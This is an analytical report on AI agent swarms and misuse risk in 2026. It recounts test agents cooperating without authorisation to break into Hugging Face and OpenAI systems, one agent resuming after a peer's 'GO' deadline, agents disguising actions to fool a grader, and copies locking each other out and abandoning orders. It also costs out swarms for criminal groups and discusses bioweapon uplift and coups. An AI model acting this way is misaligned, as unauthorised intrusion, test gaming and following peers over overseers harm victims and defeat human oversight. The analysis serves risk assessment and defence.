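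The attack grew quickly once the agents shared a way in. On 11 July, one agent read data from Hugging Face's servers, and another repeated this and posted the method on the board. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join. Over the next two days they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and login details. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

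Many agents recognised that nobody had authorised the attack, but took their peers' actions as a reason to go on. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote in its reasoning. Another agent paused because it considered the next step unauthorised. A third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as permission and continued.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with help from AI that sorts its security alerts, and cut the agents off on 13 July. It announced the breach three days later without knowing who was behind it. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where they eventually gained administrator access to a group of servers. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't connect its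 test to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed login details.

OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and was not running the monitors that normally read agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI's products behave for ordinary customers, but better evidence of what might happen with an open-weight model, since whoever runs one can leave out the monitors and train away many of its refusals.

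### Other swarms in 2026

In September 2026, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found traces of more agents that had cooperated without permission, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Between May and July, agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki to leave each other links. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The researchers believe a separate swarm was responsible, because these agents had permission to use the web.

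Some agents did more than leave messages. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reports that the nonprofit Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to attacks on Data USA, a site that displays public data, and on a website of Australia's health statistics agency. The agents had to answer questions about Australia, and when public sources didn't contain the answers, they looked for private sources. They downloaded unpublished statistics but no patient data. Transluce also found an attack on a digital library at the University of New Mexico, but could not tell whose agents carried it out.

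Models from another developer have cooperated in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had disabled some safety filters for the test, according to its *Incident Report*. According to Anderson, the institute also found that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs and used accounts those agents had created.

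According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, all of these attempts failed and the institute knows of no resulting harm. A reader's summary below Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, says Mythos 5 didn't solve its assigned challenge in any run where it took unsanctioned action. The summary attributes this to alert people, the sites' defences and agents running out of tokens. So agents from two developers have cooperated without permission, but only OpenAI's are known to have broken into anything as a result.

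### How much the sharing added

William Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the message board made the OpenAI agents more capable. They used methods other agents had posted and might have failed without them. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. For example, an agent stops when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the test is marked. Some agents on the board submitted early and arranged for the others to receive information about the marking afterwards.

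An invented example shows how large the effect of sharing could be. Suppose that an intrusion requires three discoveries in a row, and that each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, at least one of them has to make all three. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − 0.01³)^1,200 ≈ 0.1%.

If they share each discovery as soon as one of them makes it, all 1,200 can work on the next step, and the chance of success becomes

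(1 − 0.99^1,200)³ > 99.99%.

Extra copies add little to a goal that requires a chain of steps if each copy has to complete the whole chain alone. If the copies share successful results, only one of them has to succeed at each step for all of them to move on to the next. The example assumes that the copies' chances of success are independent and that they can tell when a step has worked. Sharing doesn't help if shared errors make every copy fail at the same step.

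The breach fits this picture in part. One agent was the first to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and a different agent was later the first to run code on them. But nobody has published a run of the same test without the board, so we can't tell whether one of these agents would have succeeded alone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the agents still had no general way to deceive the marking program. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

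A fair test would compare the swarm with the same number of isolated agents, and with one agent that had the whole budget. The single agent could save each discovery and continue from there, so in the invented example it would do as well as the swarm but take much longer. This is consistent with the similar yields per token in Anthropic's search for software flaws.

Sharing may also matter less as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but single copies of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. A swarm might now be useful mainly for speed, or for targets that a single agent still can't take over.

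### Three agents with conflicting orders

Agents that cooperate readily on one task may conflict on another. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to translate it into a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down each other's work, locked each other out of the system and disguised their own programs. Some runs ended when one agent had locked out its rivals. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce.

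The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, however, one copy locked out the others before restoring their access and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at cooperating and may take forceful action sooner.

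Agents that reach a truce may also leave some of their orders undone. The agents often apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. A criminal whose agents negotiated like this would avoid an endless fight but could no longer be sure which orders they would carry out.

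The experiment made conflict unavoidable by giving the agents incompatible orders. A careful operator would not give such orders on purpose, but a beginner who types vague requests into many sessions might do so by accident and would have more trouble working out what had gone wrong.

### Copies that follow the group

For a small malicious team, the most useful finding from the Hugging Face breach may be how readily agents took orders from each other, even though nobody had built a harness for this coordination. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator.

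Some agents accepted assignments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. In one case, a coordinator asked an agent with a very large remaining budget to end its run for an experiment, and the agent agreed. A gang leader rarely gets this kind of obedience, because people who work for a criminal group usually want to be paid and to avoid arrest.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learn to work together. Developers have good reason to continue this training because customers want agents that can delegate. The training may also make the models easier for a criminal to manage. Axios quotes OpenAI's Dalton, who expects attackers to use "offensive agent collectives" deliberately in the near future.

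A swarm of this size might be affordable too. The agents' records often ran to many millions of tokens. If each of the 1,200 agents used 10 million, the total would be 12 billion. Zorz's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra on the institute's hardest network work out at about $2.30 per million tokens, so the swarm would cost about $28,000. However, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. If an attacker had to pay for 20,000 agents to get the same result, it would cost about $460,000. Both sums are within an OC3 criminal syndicate's budget but above an OC2 professional's.

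Peer pressure could also help an attacker overcome the models' reluctance, as it did with the agent that received the "GO" message. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. But some left the board when they saw what the others were doing, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

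These objections didn't stop the attack, because hundreds of other agents carried on. No agent warned a person, and in a search of about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered doing so. At least with this model and these reduced safeguards, an attacker would have had little reason to fear that an agent would report them.

### Copies that drift, quarrel and attract attention

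The same obedience led the swarm far from its assignment. OpenAI had asked each agent to exploit one flaw in one program. Instead, hundreds of them spent days attacking a company to learn about a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test accepted the correct answer however an agent had obtained it, so the attack did not improve their scores. The false belief came from a published description of the test, and it spread on the board without any agent establishing that it was wrong. The mistake was plausible and redirected most of the group, which shows how copies can fail together.

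Conflicts between agents also wasted effort. Agents ignored requests to pause, overwrote each other's work and sometimes gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a plan. One evening, seven agents stopped within five minutes, probably because they had disabled themselves in a risky experiment. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. The agents then began signing important messages, but at least one accepted a signature without checking it. A criminal's swarm with the same habits might obey false orders from a rival or defender who gained access to its board.

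A criminal running a swarm might not notice if copies went off task. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else. The examples were small and obvious tests, and the agents meant to deceive the marking program, not people. But such records could also mislead an operator who relies on them to supervise a swarm, and a small team has few other ways to check what hundreds of agents are doing.

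Large amounts of activity also leave traces. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The table shows how long each main episode went unnoticed.

| Activity | Started | Noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents inside OpenAI | 12 May | late May, though OpenAI did not grasp their importance until July | an internal team |
| Attack on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | by 13 July | Hugging Face |
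| Renewed attack on OpenAI's systems | 13 July | 19 July | OpenAI |
| Unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's test | 25 July | 28 July | the institute |
| Messages on public websites | by May | September | outside researchers |

These agents made little effort to hide from people, so a swarm with instructions to stay hidden might last longer. But the agents needed only two days to get deep into Hugging Face's systems. Being noticed is a serious problem for an attacker only if defenders respond before the damage is done.

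How much drift and noise hinder an attacker depends on the goal. In a campaign against many separate victims, an agent that drifts off task wastes a few dollars, and if one victim detects the attack, that doesn't protect the others. The operator can also limit drift by giving each group of agents its own target, as in the Cairn campaign. In a long operation against one well-defended target, a single careless agent can expose the whole plan. Current swarms therefore seem better suited to attacking many separate victims, unless the team includes people who can recognise when the agents have drifted off task.

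If nobody directs a swarm, its drift from the original task is itself a danger. Anderson argues that such swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to seek help. Swarms that survive attempts to remove them will also tend to be the most persistent and the best hidden. The Hugging Face case gives this argument mixed support. The agents did look for help when they were stuck, and they rebuilt their board after OpenAI deleted it. But throughout the attack on Hugging Face, their goal was still to pass a test.

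## Scenarios for larger goals, and what would limit them

Writers on AI risk have imagined small groups swaying a country's politics, seizing control of a state or killing very large numbers of people. There is no record of a group doing any of this with AI agents, so the case that it is possible rests on argument. The arguments differ on what the copies would do and how capable the model would be.

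### Swaying opinion with fake people

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that one operator could run thousands of fake personas online. Each persona would keep a consistent identity and remember its earlier conversations. Together they would pursue a shared aim across several platforms and adapt to real users' replies, with little human oversight. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could persuade real users by faking a majority.

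In a campaign to influence voters, copies would do most of the work of writing posts, answering people and testing which messages spread, day and night. Many copies could work separately, since each person persuaded helps the campaign and the loss of one persona does it little harm. But the copies could not ensure that platforms would accept their accounts, that real users would read the posts or that people would vote differently.

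Evidence for that last step is thin. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a Twitter operation with human staff. Researchers cited by Schroeder and colleagues detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They also found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Posting far more might therefore only have reached the same people again. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff could not tailor and revise messages as quickly as AI can, and that language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. But social media users can scroll past messages that participants in a laboratory would read.

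This scenario needs little beyond current models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an experiment in which models small enough to run on a home computer were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group. Whether swarms can run themselves is less certain. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African politics, distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from human-led campaigns that use AI. It describes four levels, and agents that coordinate and adapt with reduced supervision appear only at the third.

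Platforms usually catch fake accounts by noticing that their activity is too similar to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to avoid detection by varying their style and timing. That may be hard, since agents in Anthropic's experiments often made the same choices, even picking the same title for a story. Platforms also have a financial reason to tolerate fake accounts, which inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

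Even a successful campaign would probably not meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, because that threshold does not count harm to an election.

### Seizing control of a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems that obey one person replaced them, that person could stage a coup without human supporters and ignore any strikes that followed. The paper also describes how AI company leaders could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later adopts, and how insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

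Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1–10 billion copies of a model as efficient as the human brain. Because copies don't rest, it counts them as 5–50 billion workers. They could plan, hack and design weapons, but they could not take control of an army until it had bought autonomous weapons and put them into service. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so a group might need to hack only part of a military that had already automated.

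Forethought says these scenarios depend on AI far more advanced than today's, which would surpass top human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons development. It considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters. Even a small group of them would start with the resources of a state or a leading AI company, which a criminal team renting a thousand copies of a model would not have.

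Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly expects attempts to seize power to come mostly from large, established actors. His list of them in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, starts with the Chinese Communist Party and includes AI companies. He has a different worry about individuals and small groups.

### Ability without the training

Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the two rarely occur in the same person. Someone with the training to make a biological weapon has usually spent years building a career and has a lot to lose. If an AI system could guide anybody through the work, a disturbed loner would have a trained virologist's ability without having as much to lose.

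Simple arithmetic shows why this worries him. Suppose N people want to cause mass death and each has a probability a of being able to. The expected number of capable attackers is Na. With invented figures of N = 1,000 and a = 1 in 100,000, this is 0.01. If AI raised a to 1 in 100, it would be 10, even if nobody's motives changed. Nobody knows the real values.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people may not carry out a biological attack even if they can. Such an attack takes months, may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people, so it may not appeal to the kind of person who commits mass violence. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as many people become able to carry one out. But he sees a serious risk over a few years and across millions of people, and points out that determined terrorists have been patient before.

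The essay generally assumes "powerful AI", which would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies. But in biology, Amodei thought models were already approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree but no biology training through the whole process. He adds that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas. The laboratory trial with novices that summer found no gain in completing the central tasks. Its margin of error includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic may have measured different tasks.

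The number of copies hardly matters to this argument, because one patient adviser would be enough. More copies could search more literature or review a plan, but they would not supply equipment, materials or people with hands-on experience.

### Physical work and accomplices

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, shows how much the physical work involved can limit an attack. The group was skilled and strongly motivated. Its attack killed 14 people and injured hundreds, passing the 50-casualty threshold, but Amodei notes that contagious agents were beyond even this group's abilities. More copies of a text-based adviser would have helped with only some of its problems.

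One reply is that AI can get physical work done indirectly. The powerful AI Amodei describes could order materials, direct experiments and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Controls on materials are also weaker than they could be. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that should have raised an alarm, and US federal law does not require suppliers to screen orders. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1, but acknowledges that matching people at all tasks will take significant technical progress.

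AI can also weaken this limit by reducing the number of accomplices a plot needs. Suppose each member has an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away. The chance that a ten-person plot leaks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With two people, the risk of betrayal is about 10%. If copies did the research and planning of the other eight people in a team of ten, the plotters would lose no physical labour and would avoid most of that risk. This assumes that the copies wouldn't alert anyone. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face warned a person.

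### Supervision by developers

A developer that runs its own model can watch how customers use it, block dangerous answers and close accounts. Amodei accepts that people can persuade any model to give answers it was trained to refuse. Anthropic uses a separate program, called a classifier, to detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei reports that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and he worries that competitors will leave them out to save money.

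A harness also makes misuse harder to detect because it divides work among subagents. Each may receive a task that looks ordinary, so a safeguard that judges one request at a time can miss the overall purpose of the tasks. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish advertising from fraud. It therefore recommends placing most defences where the harm would occur, such as in the recipient's email filter.

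Developers can respond by looking at all of an account's sessions together, and then large numbers work against the attacker. If a monitor flags only 0.5% of harmful sessions, and does so independently, the chance that it flags at least one of a thousand is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

False alarms limit what the developer can do with that flag. A monitor that flags one innocent session in a thousand will raise about ten alarms for an honest company that runs 10,000 sessions. The developer therefore can't close every account that triggers an alarm, and investigating takes time. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic caught the group only after a handful of successful intrusions.

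### Money and computing power

Cost barely limits the cheapest kinds of harm. The Cairn operator paid about $50 in tokens per breach. Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat well-known disinformation, targeted email, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of them would run on consumer hardware, and ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would cover even the high estimates. Puri cautions that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign. Governments can't block these attacks by restricting chips without harming businesses that use AI, because ordinary business uses need more computing power than the attacks do.

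Harder targets cost more to attack, and money may not be enough. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 in computing. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000, according to the Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). The extra money did not make up for the model's limits, although a better model might succeed.

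The largest scenarios are far beyond a small team's budget. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a copy that produces text at the speed of human thought costs about $1,300 a year. A million copies would cost $1.3 billion a year, more than the budget of an OC5 operation. At current prices, a criminal might run a thousand copies, but only a company or state with its own data centres could attempt Forethought's scenario, which has at least a billion. This limit may weaken as prices fall.

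### The delay before anyone can download a model

Developers can't supervise how people use open-weight models. The AI Security Institute reports that the safeguards on recent open models offered hardly any resistance in its tests, and that a developer can't withdraw a model once others have copies. The remaining limit is the delay between the best closed models and open ones of similar ability.

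Epoch AI, the research group that ran the browser tests, tracks this delay. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the earlier GLM-5.2 about as good at cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older.

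| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These estimates come from different tests, so they can't show whether the delay is growing.

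One open-weight model has already come close to the hacking ability of a closed model that its developer held back. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was also strong at this. In simulated tests, simple methods got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked against the protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI also found Z.ai's safeguards weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's risky biology and hacking tasks.

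Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai tried to protect the newer model by filtering risky requests, monitoring, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Critics told the reporters that such measures are harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model.

### Who gains more from open models

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the most capable models.

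Defenders of openness cite the July attack on Hugging Face. Forlini reports that the closed model the company first turned to refused to help because of its safeguards. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to fend off the agents. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software need such tools too, since developers of closed models may give access only to selected partners.

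The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues more broadly in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He adds that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. That suggests AI would help experts little, but it doesn't cover people like the beginner who broke into 14 companies. Saxe also concedes that attackers can retrain an open model until it is more useful to them than a closed one. He still favours wide access because he thinks the outcome depends on which side adopts the tools faster.

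Nathan Lambert, a prominent sceptic who writes about open models, became less confident in autumn 2026. Early that autumn, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview openly in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk, and noted that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without a disaster. "Black October" followed, with a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it", and doubts that "fine" is the right word for such an expensive period of repairs.

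Neither side has decisive evidence. Nobody has shown that open models caused the rush of disclosures, which could also reflect defenders finding flaws first. Two or three months without a catastrophe is a short test, because attackers need time to learn a new model and some of what they have done with it may still be undiscovered.

### Defenders with many copies

Defenders can use many copies to search for vulnerabilities, as attackers can. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Organisations also have advantages on their own systems, because they can read all their code, run agents without hiding them and test a repair before release.

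But a defender who searches first may still miss the flaw that an attacker finds. If a defender had used the large swarm in Anthropic's experiment on open-source software, and an attacker the independent agents, the attacker would still have had nine flaws to exploit. Because an attacker may need only one flaw, a defender has to repair nearly all the serious ones.

Repairs also take several steps. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write a repair, test it and release it, and then users have to install it. Copies can speed up the early steps but can't make a hospital or factory restart its machines to install one. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit flaws that were known but not yet repaired. The PaperCut campaign, which began within days of the company's warning, fits that prediction.

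The browser experiment shows how little time there now is to get repairs to users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes some repairs before it delivers them. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could turn those repairs into working attacks on users still waiting for the update. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack. New versions came out about once a week, so an attacker could have had several days to use each one.

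The six successes are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* reports that every attack also relied on the same previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers warned it. Lambert adds that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. The experiment does show that publishing a repair can help attackers before it protects users. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a repair and getting it to users, which depends more on how they release updates than on how many copies of a model they run.

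### Expert judgements of the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most general sceptical case. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades because people and institutions are slow to change how they work. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. A model may be excellent at planning and still lack the money, permission or equipment to carry out the plan. For misuse, they recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to restrict access to capable models.

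Their distinction explains well why copies alone can't stage a coup or run a laboratory. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where agents have gained access to more than 100 companies without waiting for anyone to adopt the technology. An attacker doesn't need an institution to change its habits, and may benefit if the institution is slow to change.

Scenario writers see more danger but have little data. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates war as the greatest threat, and biological weapons and cyberattacks as the most dangerous weapons in the near term. In one scenario, state-backed hackers disrupt banks so badly that tens of millions of people lose access to their money. The attack spreads because many services depend on similar AI systems, so the fragility of the target matters as much as the size of the team. Martin bases the ratings on intuition,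 and the researchers in the 2019 survey behind the work reported a median confidence of 2 out of 7.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, but finds that practical barriers make it uncertain how much the overall risk had risen. It also leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. The report came out in February 2026, before Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face breach and the autumn's campaigns.

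Developers have since rated the risks of their own models higher, at least for hacking. OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra its highest risk rating for cybersecurity. Anthropic has applied stricter protections against biological misuse since Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. Such decisions are partly precautionary, since a company may add safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, without estimating how likely an attack is. They also apply to the company's own model under its own conditions of access, so they are of little help in judging what a small team could do with an open-weight model and its own harness.
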